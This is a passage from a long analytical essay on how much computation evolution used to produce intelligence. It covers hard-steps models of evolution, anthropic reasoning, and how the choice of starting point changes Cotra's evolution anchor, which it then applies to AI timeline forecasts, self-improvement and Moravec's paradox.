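| Last 600 million years | First neurons | 28% | 48% | 68% |

If evolution had five hard steps, starting the count at the first primates instead of the hominins multiplies the total computation by about 2,000 but has only a 6% chance of adding another hard step. Even a count that starts at the first neurons has a 52% chance of including none of the other four. On average, 3.4 of those four happened before neurons existed, which supports the view that engineers can skip much of what was difficult for evolution.

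These chances don't depend on what the steps were. Carter's 2007 list has six steps: the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, large animals and civilization. Large animals appeared about 600 million years ago, around the time of the first neurons, so whether Cotra's count includes that step depends on exactly when the count begins.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has happened since our line split from the chimpanzees'. The table supports this, since the chance of a second hard step in that time is only about 0.6%. Ege Erdil argues in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* that the change from ape to human was too quick to include even one.

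Which of them is right depends on what the last step required. Suppose it required an ape's brain, and such brains had existed for ten million years when it happened. About a billion years of habitable time remained, and a hard step was about equally likely to come at any point in that time, so it had about a 1% chance of coming in the first ten million years. An easy step with an average wait of ten million years would have had a 63% chance. The early date would then be evidence of about 60 to 1 that the step was easy. But if the step could have started from many kinds of brain, including a crow's, it had been possible for much longer, and the date is only weak evidence either way.

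The model also can't detect a step that evolution gets only one chance at. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve easily but that most kinds can't develop into human-level brains. Whichever kind came first would occupy the available niches and keep out better ones. Most planets would then never produce intelligence, but those that did would produce it on the same schedule as if no luck had been involved. The MIRI slides' suggestion that our flatworm-like ancestor had a lucky nervous system describes such a step, so the dates are no evidence against it.

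Catastrophes could also make the table misleading. If an asteroid can wipe out the animals that have passed a hard step, the planets that produce intelligence tend to be those where the remaining steps followed quickly. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, find that if catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, hard steps come faster toward the present. The last 500 million years could then contain unrecognized hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom expect the effect to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe, because more time also gives hard steps more chances to happen.

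### Can the dates show how hard the steps were?

Carter's model assumes that the steps were hard and estimates how many there were. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) instead fixes the number of steps and estimates how long each would take on average. One version has four steps: life 3.8 billion years ago, cells with a nucleus 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and human intelligence today.

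They first assumed that each average could be anything from about five minutes, roughly the fastest that bacteria could possibly divide, to 10^19 years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. They then updated these probabilities using the dates, correcting for the observation selection effect.

| Chance that a planet like Earth produces intelligence | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
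|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in 10^12 | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in 10^24 | 71% | 11% |

The dates are strong evidence against fast steps, since a step that took a billion years is unlikely to take a hundred million on average. But we can't use them to tell a slow step from an extremely slow one, for the same reason that we can't tell the hard locks apart. How improbable intelligence looks therefore depends on the longest average time we assume is possible before considering the dates. If that limit were 16 billion years instead of 10^19, there would be a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a one in ten chance of evolving intelligence.

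Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unreasonable, because a step might require a rare combination of many parts. They compare this to a protein of 300 units finding its shape at random among more than 10^285 possibilities. This is a good reason not to exclude extremely rare steps, but it isn't evidence that any of the four was extremely rare. The figures in the table's last column depend as much on the starting assumptions as on the fossil record.

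A second independent origin of life or of cells with a nucleus would show that the step was not extremely rare. So would evidence that life began within five million years of Earth becoming habitable. Evidence that cells with a nucleus existed 3 billion years ago would not be enough, since it would still be consistent with such cells taking more than a trillion years to evolve on average.

Small, dim stars called red dwarfs provide another test. They last about a trillion years, and the chance of completing the hard steps grows as a power of the time available. If their planets were as suitable as Earth, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that each would be 10^4 to 10^10 times as likely to produce intelligence. Most civilizations should then orbit red dwarfs, but ours doesn't. The team therefore predicts that something makes those planets far less habitable. If they turn out to be good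 places for complex life, that would count against the hard-steps model.

Charles Lineweaver, who reviewed the study, objects to applying it to other planets. In an exchange of letters with Hanson in Inference (2022), he argues that "advanced life" is a category with one member, like Asian elephants, so there's no reason to expect other planets to produce it. He points out that continents where our ancestors were absent went tens of millions of years without producing anything like human technology. Hanson replies that if Earth is a random sample of the planets that produced advanced life, its chance of doing so was probably typical of theirs. Lineweaver's objection is weaker against estimates of evolution's search, because these concern how likely evolution would be to succeed if rerun from Earth's starting conditions.

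### Did the environment set the pace?

Carter saw no reason for intelligence to have arrived much later than evolution alone would have required. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that geologists can think of many reasons for such a delay. They propose that there were no hard steps, and that each major event happened reasonably soon after the environment allowed it. They present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have disproved Carter's model.

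Oxygen is the main example Mills and colleagues give. The air contained almost none for the first half of Earth's history. Humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's level, judging by the highest places where people live permanently. Mills and colleagues think that much oxygen became reliably available only about 400 million years ago. Open fires need nearly 88%, so early industry would also have been impossible before then. Animals and cells with a nucleus can live on much less, but even they probably could not have survived before about 2.2 billion years ago.

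This changes Carter's calculation. If Earth became habitable for humans 400 million years ago and will remain so for another billion, we appeared 29% of the way through the habitable period instead of 73%. If that period contained one hard step, 29% of successful planets would have finished as early as we did, compared with 0.29^5, or 0.2%, if it contained five.

Carter considered this objection in 2007 and accepted that a window limited by oxygen would return the estimate to one or two hard steps. But life produced the oxygen, so the long wait for it might itself have been due to a hard step. Mills and colleagues answer that once bacteria had evolved photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the gas would probably have built up eventually. The origin of this kind of photosynthesis could still be a hard step, since it seems to have happened only once.

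They also doubt that a change happening only once is good evidence that it was a hard step. The first organisms to make a change may take over the niche and keep out later ones, or destroy the conditions that made the change possible, as life did when it added oxygen to the air. Or the change may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out.

An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily the last of these could escape notice. Plants and most algae can photosynthesize because one of their ancestors took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But *Paulinella*'s ancestors took in a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago, and it now photosynthesizes for the amoeba. Biologists know of just three species that carry this bacterium. If they had lived and died out before the first animals, nobody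 would know that photosynthesis had been acquired this way twice.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he updated in February 2025. He grants that any one of the events might have been delayed until conditions were right. But he objects that the gaps between them are similar in length, both to each other and to the billion years that Earth has left. Hard steps would explain these similarities, which would otherwise look like a remarkable coincidence.

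The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by no more than a factor of two or three. But the model predicts even spacing only as an average over many planets. Five random dates divide a period into six parts, and on average the shortest part is about 3% of the total and the longest about 41%. Earth's history is more regular than the model predicts, perhaps because several authors chose their candidates partly for their even spacing.

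Hanson's other objection is that we see no sign of alien civilizations. If every step up to ours is easy, something later must almost always prevent civilizations from spreading visibly through space. Mills and colleagues don't find this puzzling, because astronomers have searched very little of the sky for signals. Their answer is fair for faint signals, but less so for civilizations that rebuild whole galaxies, which are the kind Hanson has in mind.

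*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) combines the two views. It keeps the hard steps but adds the time the planet took to respond to them. Oxygen took about half a billion years to build up after oxygen-releasing photosynthesis evolved, and more than a billion years passed between the first cells with a nucleus and large animals. Allowing for such delays leaves two or three hard steps. The two candidates Watson discusses, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and cells with a nucleus, both evolved long before neurons, so a span beginning at any of the four starting points would exclude them.

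Observations of other planets' atmospheres may eventually settle the question. Watson predicts that astronomers may find planets with air like the early Earth's but probably none with oxygen-rich air like today's. Mills and colleagues expect both kinds of atmosphere to be common, depending on the planet's age.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says the criticism has blunted the impact of "grabby aliens", Hanson's model of how expanding civilizations spread through the universe, which relies on hard steps. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) still treats the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks. These are close to the two hard steps Carter first suggested, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. If language was a hard step, all four starting points come before it.

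### Is our existence evidence?

In Carter's argument, our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, because of the observation selection effect. Whether this is right depends on how one should reason about being an observer. Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to explain the two leading views.

God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes up alone in a numbered room. You are one of them, and you then learn that your room is one of the first ten.

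Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A low number is certain under heads but has only a 1% chance under tails, so seeing one makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see your number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing a low number cancels this advantage, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

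Two theories can take the place of the coin. In the first, most planets with life produce intelligence, and in the second, only one in 10^1000 does. Under self-sampling, our existence alone doesn't favor either theory, because every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Carter reasons this way. Under self-indication, our existence raises the odds of the first theory over the second by a factor of 10^1000, which would outweigh any biological evidence against it.

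Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that self-indication would overturn their result, but they point out that it also practically guarantees a huge or infinite universe before considering any astronomical evidence. Even self-indication doesn't require intelligence to be as easy as possible to evolve, because if intelligence evolved very quickly everywhere, few civilizations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. Shulman and Bostrom add that if advanced civilizations run simulations containing enormous numbers of observers, a few civilizations could produce as many observers as a crowded galaxy. Intelligence could then be several orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

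*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarizes Daniel Whitmire's objection to Carter, which supports a similar conclusion. Carter gives life on Earth a probability of 1 whether or not life starts easily, because we already know that it happened. Whitmire argues that we should judge a theory by how probable it made the evidence beforehand, even if the evidence is old. Life on Earth was more probable if life starts easily, so its existence favors that theory. But nobody could have observed the opposite result, which is why Carter set the evidence aside.

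### Adding the planets that failed

If most planets fail to evolve intelligence, the expected computation per success has to include the failures, as it did for the computer programs that evolved EQU. If Earth's chance of success was one in 10^20, repeating Cotra's 10^41 FLOP until it worked would take 10^61 FLOP on average.

Erdil argues that the correction should be much smaller if an engineer runs one long search instead of many parallel ones. With *n* hard steps, the chance of success grows as the *n*th power of the search time, so making up for a chance of one in 10^20 takes about 20/*n* extra orders of magnitude of time. One hard step would add 20 orders of magnitude, two would add 10, and ten would add two.

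The figure of 10^20 comes from Hanson's grabby aliens model, which implies about one expanding civilization per 10^20 planets. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson estimates about six hard steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve. By Erdil's rule, that range would add between 1.7 and 6.7 orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt put the correction at up to six orders of magnitude, which raises Cotra's total to between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP, but they warn that the correction depends heavily on Hanson's model. Erdil also worries that in an infinite universe nothing limits how many planets might have failed for each success.

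Six orders of magnitude is also not a true maximum, because Erdil's rule works only if the steps are about equally hard. Suppose there are five steps and the overall chance is one in 10^20. If the steps are equally hard, each takes about 4,000 times Earth's habitable lifetime, and all five together take about 20,000 lifetimes. But if four of them take ten lifetimes each, the fifth must take about 8 × 10^13 lifetimes, and the correction is 14 orders of magnitude instead of four. We can't tell from the dates which case is closer to the truth, because we can't infer from them how the difficulty was divided among the steps.

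The correction also depends on where the search starts, because only the hard steps after that point increase the amount of search needed. If the search starts with neurons, for example, a planet where life never began doesn't add to that amount.

In the earlier case of five equally hard steps, if only the last one, human-level intelligence, came after the first neurons, it would take about 2 × 10^13 years on average. With Cotra's worms running the whole time at 10^25 FLOP/s, the search would need about 6 × 10^45 FLOP. If the step could happen only in a population like the early hominins, at 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, it would need about 3 × 10^40 FLOP, about three million times the uncorrected hominin total. But the speed of human evolution counts most strongly against the step having been hard if the step required an ape's brain. If the step was easy, and evolution from the chosen starting point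 up to the apes was easy too, no correction is needed.

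## How the choice of span is used in arguments about AI

Cotra's forecast combines six estimates of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. The evolution anchor is the highest. Cotra gives each estimate a weight, which is her probability that it comes closest to the truth:

| Estimate | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns roughly as efficiently as a child | 10^28 | 5% |
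| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback takes up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes between 9 hours and 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Engineers repeat the search from the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

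The remaining 10% covers the possibility that AI needs more than any of these estimates suggest. Epoch AI's summary gives slightly different weights for the neural networks but the same 10% for evolution.

The horizon is how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. A grammatical mistake is obvious within seconds, but it may take years to find out whether selling a company was wise. Longer horizons increase the computation needed for training because each piece of feedback requires more.

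### What a shorter span does to the forecast

Starting the count at the hominins would lower the evolution anchor to about 10^34 FLOP, between the genome estimate and the medium-horizon one. Its closeness to the genome estimate is a coincidence, since that estimate is based on a hypothetical model with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters that learns from tasks lasting years, not on the number of hominins.

Lowering the anchor from 10^41 to 10^34 FLOP would hardly change the middle of the forecast. With Cotra's weights, the average of the six estimates, taken in orders of magnitude, would fall from about 3.5 × 10^34 to 6 × 10^33 FLOP. This is a drop of less than one order of magnitude, because the anchor has so little weight.

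The change matters more at the top of the range. Cotra puts the chance that AI needs more computation than the evolution anchor at about 10%. She could see someone defending 25%, but not 50%. Her main reason is that AI had already matched some abilities that animals evolved, such as recognizing objects, with far less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The nematodes in Cotra's estimate perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second, so if engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

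The anchor works as a cautious upper limit because it asks so little of engineers. They need only a random net of a few dozen nerve cells and a method of search at least as good as natural selection. If Earth wasn't unusually lucky, 10^41 FLOP should then be enough. The hominin figure asks for much more, because it takes an ape's brain as given:

computation needed ≤ cost of finding an ape-level design + 10^34 FLOP

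Engineers without a design equivalent to an ape's brain also have to find one. The only upper limit evolution provides for that step is the search that led to apes, which brings the total back to about 10^41. The hominin figure is therefore an upper limit only for engineers who already have such a design. Today's AI is far better than an ape at mathematics but far worse at climbing trees, so it's hard to say whether they do.

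### How the forecast has held up

Cotra's forecast put the arrival of transformative AI around 2050. Scott Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that the method was mostly sound but the date was about twenty years too late. The main mistake was underestimating the rate of progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, based largely on one study of image recognition, but the actual improvement was about 200% a year. The computation available for training also grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth from both combined.

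Alexander puts the training of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, at about 10^23 FLOP. If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, a leading model in 2026 would use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 15 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor and nearly eight below the hominin total. But Cotra's estimates assume 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to include six years of efficiency gains. These raise the 2026 figure to the equivalent of about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, which is above her lifetime estimate and below her short-horizon one.

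Faster growth also makes the choice of span less important:

| Growth in effective computation | Years from GPT-3 to 10^34 FLOP | Years from GPT-3 to 10^41 FLOP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra expected | 20 | 32 | 13 |
| 10.7-fold a year, as it turned out | 11 | 17 | 7 |

This is a simple extrapolation. Cotra assumed that growth would slow as training runs became a noticeable share of the economy, and a slowdown would delay reaching the larger total more than the smaller one.

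Alexander finds that the highest and lowest anchors nearly cancel out, so keeping only the estimate for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is ten thousand times Cotra's figure, and agrees with her that all animals other than nematodes contribute a negligible share of the computation. That is wrong if a fish's neurons do as much computation as ours, because fish would then contribute a hundred times as much as nematodes.

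Alexander's case against the short-horizon estimate is also weaker than it looks. He argues that a horizon of seconds can't be enough, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and isn't yet transformative. But Cotra's horizon is the time feedback takes during training, not the length of the tasks a model can do. A model can learn mostly from quick feedback, such as whether it predicted the next word, and still do long tasks. When Alexander wrote, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had already measured models doing tasks that take people hours, and close to a full day. If short-horizon training accounts for much of that ability, the estimates that require less compute look more plausible, and the evolution anchor looks even more like a loose upper limit.

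### Does each gain cost more than the last?

The length of the search also comes up in arguments about whether AI could rapidly improve itself. An AI that is good at AI research could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The complexity objection is that each gain in intelligence is harder to find than the last, so the process would slow down.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's *New report*, a 2013 post announcing a paper on self-improving AI, supported this view with mathematical models of problem-solving. In these models, the value of each part of a solution depends on several other parts, and improvements become harder to find as the solution gets better.

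The objection that rising difficulty will stop the process holds only if difficulty rises faster than ability, because the AI doing the research is also getting better. Suppose each improvement makes the AI work 10% faster on the next one. If each improvement is 20% harder than the last, it takes 1.2 ÷ 1.1 = 1.09 times as long, and after 20 improvements the wait has grown nearly sixfold. If each is only 5% harder, it takes 0.95 times as long, and after 20 the wait has shrunk to about two-fifths of what it was.

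A long span seems to support the claim that intelligence is hard to improve. If human intelligence took 600 million years and 10^41 FLOP to find, the next improvement ought to take a lot of compute too. A short span seems to weaken the claim, because it means a modest search was enough to turn an ape into a species that builds computers.

Each use assumes what it is supposed to prove. A large total doesn't show that later steps took more compute than earlier ones, since the early steps could have taken the most. Nor does it show that the search was for intelligence, because most of the 10^41 FLOP went into the ordinary lives of worms. Using the short span means attributing the whole difference between apes and people to the last six million years. If the ape's brain was already close to a much more capable one, most of the search had happened earlier, and there might be no similarly large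 improvement close to the human brain.

The assumed population size can even reverse the trend in the lineage count. If 100,000 of our ancestors were always alive, the computation per stage rises from the fish to the hominins, which makes it look as if later advances in intelligence took more computation. It falls, suggesting the opposite, if the small early animals had larger populations. In either case, we can't calculate the computation per unit of intelligence gained, because nobody has a unit for intelligence.

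### Why did the hominins advance so quickly?

Yudkowsky avoids some of these problems by comparing stages within the hominin record. He argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that if gains had become much harder to find, later stages should have taken much longer than earlier ones. By his dates, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to us. He accepts that named species are arbitrary markers, but thinks that brain sizes, tools and campfires also show progress that was steady or slightly accelerating.

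He also asks why no other species is close behind humans. By contrast, many species are poisonous, and none is far ahead of all the others. If grammar had been much harder to evolve than simple words, chimpanzees should have had time to evolve simple words while hominins were evolving grammar. This argument assumes that chimpanzees were under selection pressure to talk.

Yudkowsky also takes the growth of the brain as evidence that additional brain tissue had started to bring more benefit, presumably thanks to better wiring. In his view, it doesn't show what size alone can do. But if meat or cooking made a large brain easier to feed, brains could have grown without any improvement in how they worked.

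Yudkowsky concedes that selection on hominin brains may have become much stronger, perhaps a thousand times as strong. Two million years could then contain as much selection for intelligence as all of earlier animal history, and the short span would be short only in years. He thinks two features of natural selection limit how far this can rescue the complexity objection:

- **Mutations that depend on one another have to spread in order.** A mutation that gives its carriers 3% more offspring takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. If each one had to wait for the one before it, only about 310 could have followed one another in the 240,000 generations since the split from the chimpanzees. That fits a human brain that still looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain.
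- **A mutation with too small an advantage usually disappears.** Its chance of spreading shrinks along with its advantage, so if the benefits had dwindled to almost nothing, evolution would have stalled.

The second point is that a gain in offspring isn't the same as a gain in intelligence. If everyone wanted the cleverest mate, a tiny gain in cleverness could have brought a large gain in offspring, and selection would have continued even while the gains in intelligence shrank. Yudkowsky recognizes this possibility but thinks finding shrinking gains in the hominin record requires a strained reading of the evidence.

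Yudkowsky then argues that a problem should be no harder for engineers than it was for natural selection, because engineers can plan ahead. If they needed 80 years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to match modern humans, since that last stretch was much easier for evolution. But the early stages might be far easier for engineers than they were for evolution, and the last stage only slightly easier, in which case both could take equally long. Yudkowsky considers this possible but unlikely. AI has since developed in a very different order from animals, which makes it seem more likely.

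Human success may also have come from crossing a single threshold. People can pass on what they learn, and they far outnumber chimpanzees, so much of the difference between the two species may not be due to individual brains. Making a brain larger can't by itself repeat that kind of gain. Yudkowsky replies that people may have barely crossed the threshold, since they can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, whereas AI systems could.

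Paul Christiano, who commissioned the count of neuron-years, disagrees about what selection favored. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the researcher Richard Ngo, quotes his argument that chimpanzees gain little from being good at technology, science or passing on knowledge, so selection hardly favored those abilities in them. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore remain unselected for a long time. When selection began to favor these abilities in hominins, progress looked sudden. AI developers always select for usefulness, so Christiano expects AI to improve more steadily.

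If he is right, neither span measures how hard it is to find intelligence. The long span mostly covers selection for other things. The short span starts when many easy improvements were available, so it underestimates how hard later improvements are. The complexity objection could then be true of AI beyond the human level even though the hominins advanced quickly.

Ngo doubts both halves of the argument. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 15%.

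Animals may lack culture because it is useless to them until their other abilities are good enough. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The skill then passes through an average of 1/(1 − *p*) learners before someone gets it wrong:

- *p* = 0.90: 10 learners
- *p* = 0.95: 20 learners
- *p* = 0.99: 100 learners

A small improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more valuable, and progress would then be sudden even if selection had favored culture all along. Ngo assigns a probability of 40% to this kind of explanation, 45% to Christiano's explanation that selection didn't favor culture directly, and 15% to the possibility that culture was too complex for animals to evolve.

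Developers can also overlook things, as when many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons*. Ngo adds that training, not the developers, works out most of the details of a modern model, so developers may miss an important idea or fail to train for the ability they want. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't fully answer Christiano, whose argument depends more on what developers select for than on how thorough they are. Developers notice when a model becomes more useful, whereas evolution never rewarded chimpanzees for being useful to a civilization.

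So far the record supports Christiano on how steady progress would be. Alexander finds that AI has mostly improved along predictable curves since 2020, with one bend around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering. He also thought that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development, so the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency came mostly from human researchers. That gain is better evidence about the complexity objection than any count of ancient animals, because it suggests that people could still find improvements, although spending on computers was also rising. It doesn't show whether AI could keep up that pace by itself.

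### Old abilities and new ones

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play checkers as well as an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution had been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent, and we find it hard because we are not yet very good at it.

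AI in 2026 fits the view that the older abilities took most of the search. Models write fluently, prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and complete programming tasks that would take a person hours. Robots are much less dependable at handling unfamiliar objects in someone's home, which a child can do. If the older abilities did take most of the search, the short hominin total is roughly what one would expect for the newer ones.

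Older abilities haven't always been harder for AI, though. Sight is far older than language, but neural networks made their breakthrough in recognizing photographs in 2012, years before they could write a coherent page. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. If difficulty followed the totals, everything before the hominins would take ten million times as much computation as the step from ape to human, and nothing in AI suggests a difference that large.

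An ability's age also overstates how much search it needed. Animals could see long before they had eyes like a hawk's, and selection went on improving sight for as long as better sight was useful. Some of the hundreds of millions of years of selection on sight produced refinements that a robot does not need.

A more serious difficulty is that language models learn from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved and whose knowledge had built up over thousands of years. The models therefore start with results of the search that the hominin total is supposed to measure. Their success with language doesn't show that the last stage of evolution took little computation. That stage might have taken an enormous amount and still have led to books that a model can learn from with little computation.

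Some of what they inherit can be put in FLOP. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which is roughly 2 × 10^11 words. Cotra puts a good typing speed at slightly more than a word per second. At one word per second and 10^15 FLOP/s per brain:

2 × 10^11 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s = 2 × 10^26 FLOP

The writers' brains thus did about two thousand times as much computation as the training did, not counting the years they spent learning to write or the evolution before them. This is still far less than the hominin total. The text's value comes from what it contains, and the computation that went into typing it is a poor measure of that value.

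Inheritance also offers a different explanation of Moravec's paradox. People have written down a great deal of mathematics and programming but very little about how hard to grip a wet glass. Robots may lag because they have less to learn from, not because evolution took longer to find movement. If so, they should improve quickly once developers have recorded enough people and machines doing physical work, whereas they should still lag after that if movement is inherently hard.

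The choice of span also bears on whether AI will repeat the hominins' sudden rise. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the usual analogy, which is that evolution built human brains whose learning then outpaced evolution, so AI training might build something that learns much faster than the training itself. One reason to agree is that much of the hominins' rise came from learning to accumulate knowledge, and language models inherit that knowledge from their training data.

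Inheritance can't explain everything that models do. AI has recently settled conjectures whose proofs nobody had written down, so the models must have found the proofs, though they used methods and concepts that people had developed. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, although its designers gave it the rules and a clear measure of success.

A test without inheritance would have to place AI agents in a simulated world with no human text and see what they develop. Cotra describes a version in which agents compete and cooperate for several simulated years at a time, so that cleverer agents do better, as cleverer individuals presumably did among our ancestors. OpenAI had already tried something similar on a very small scale, with two teams playing hide-and-seek in a simple environment. Over many games, the agents developed strategies and counter-strategies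 that nobody had taught them, including using objects as tools. This is some evidence that competition can produce new abilities without human examples, though these abilities were far simpler than language.
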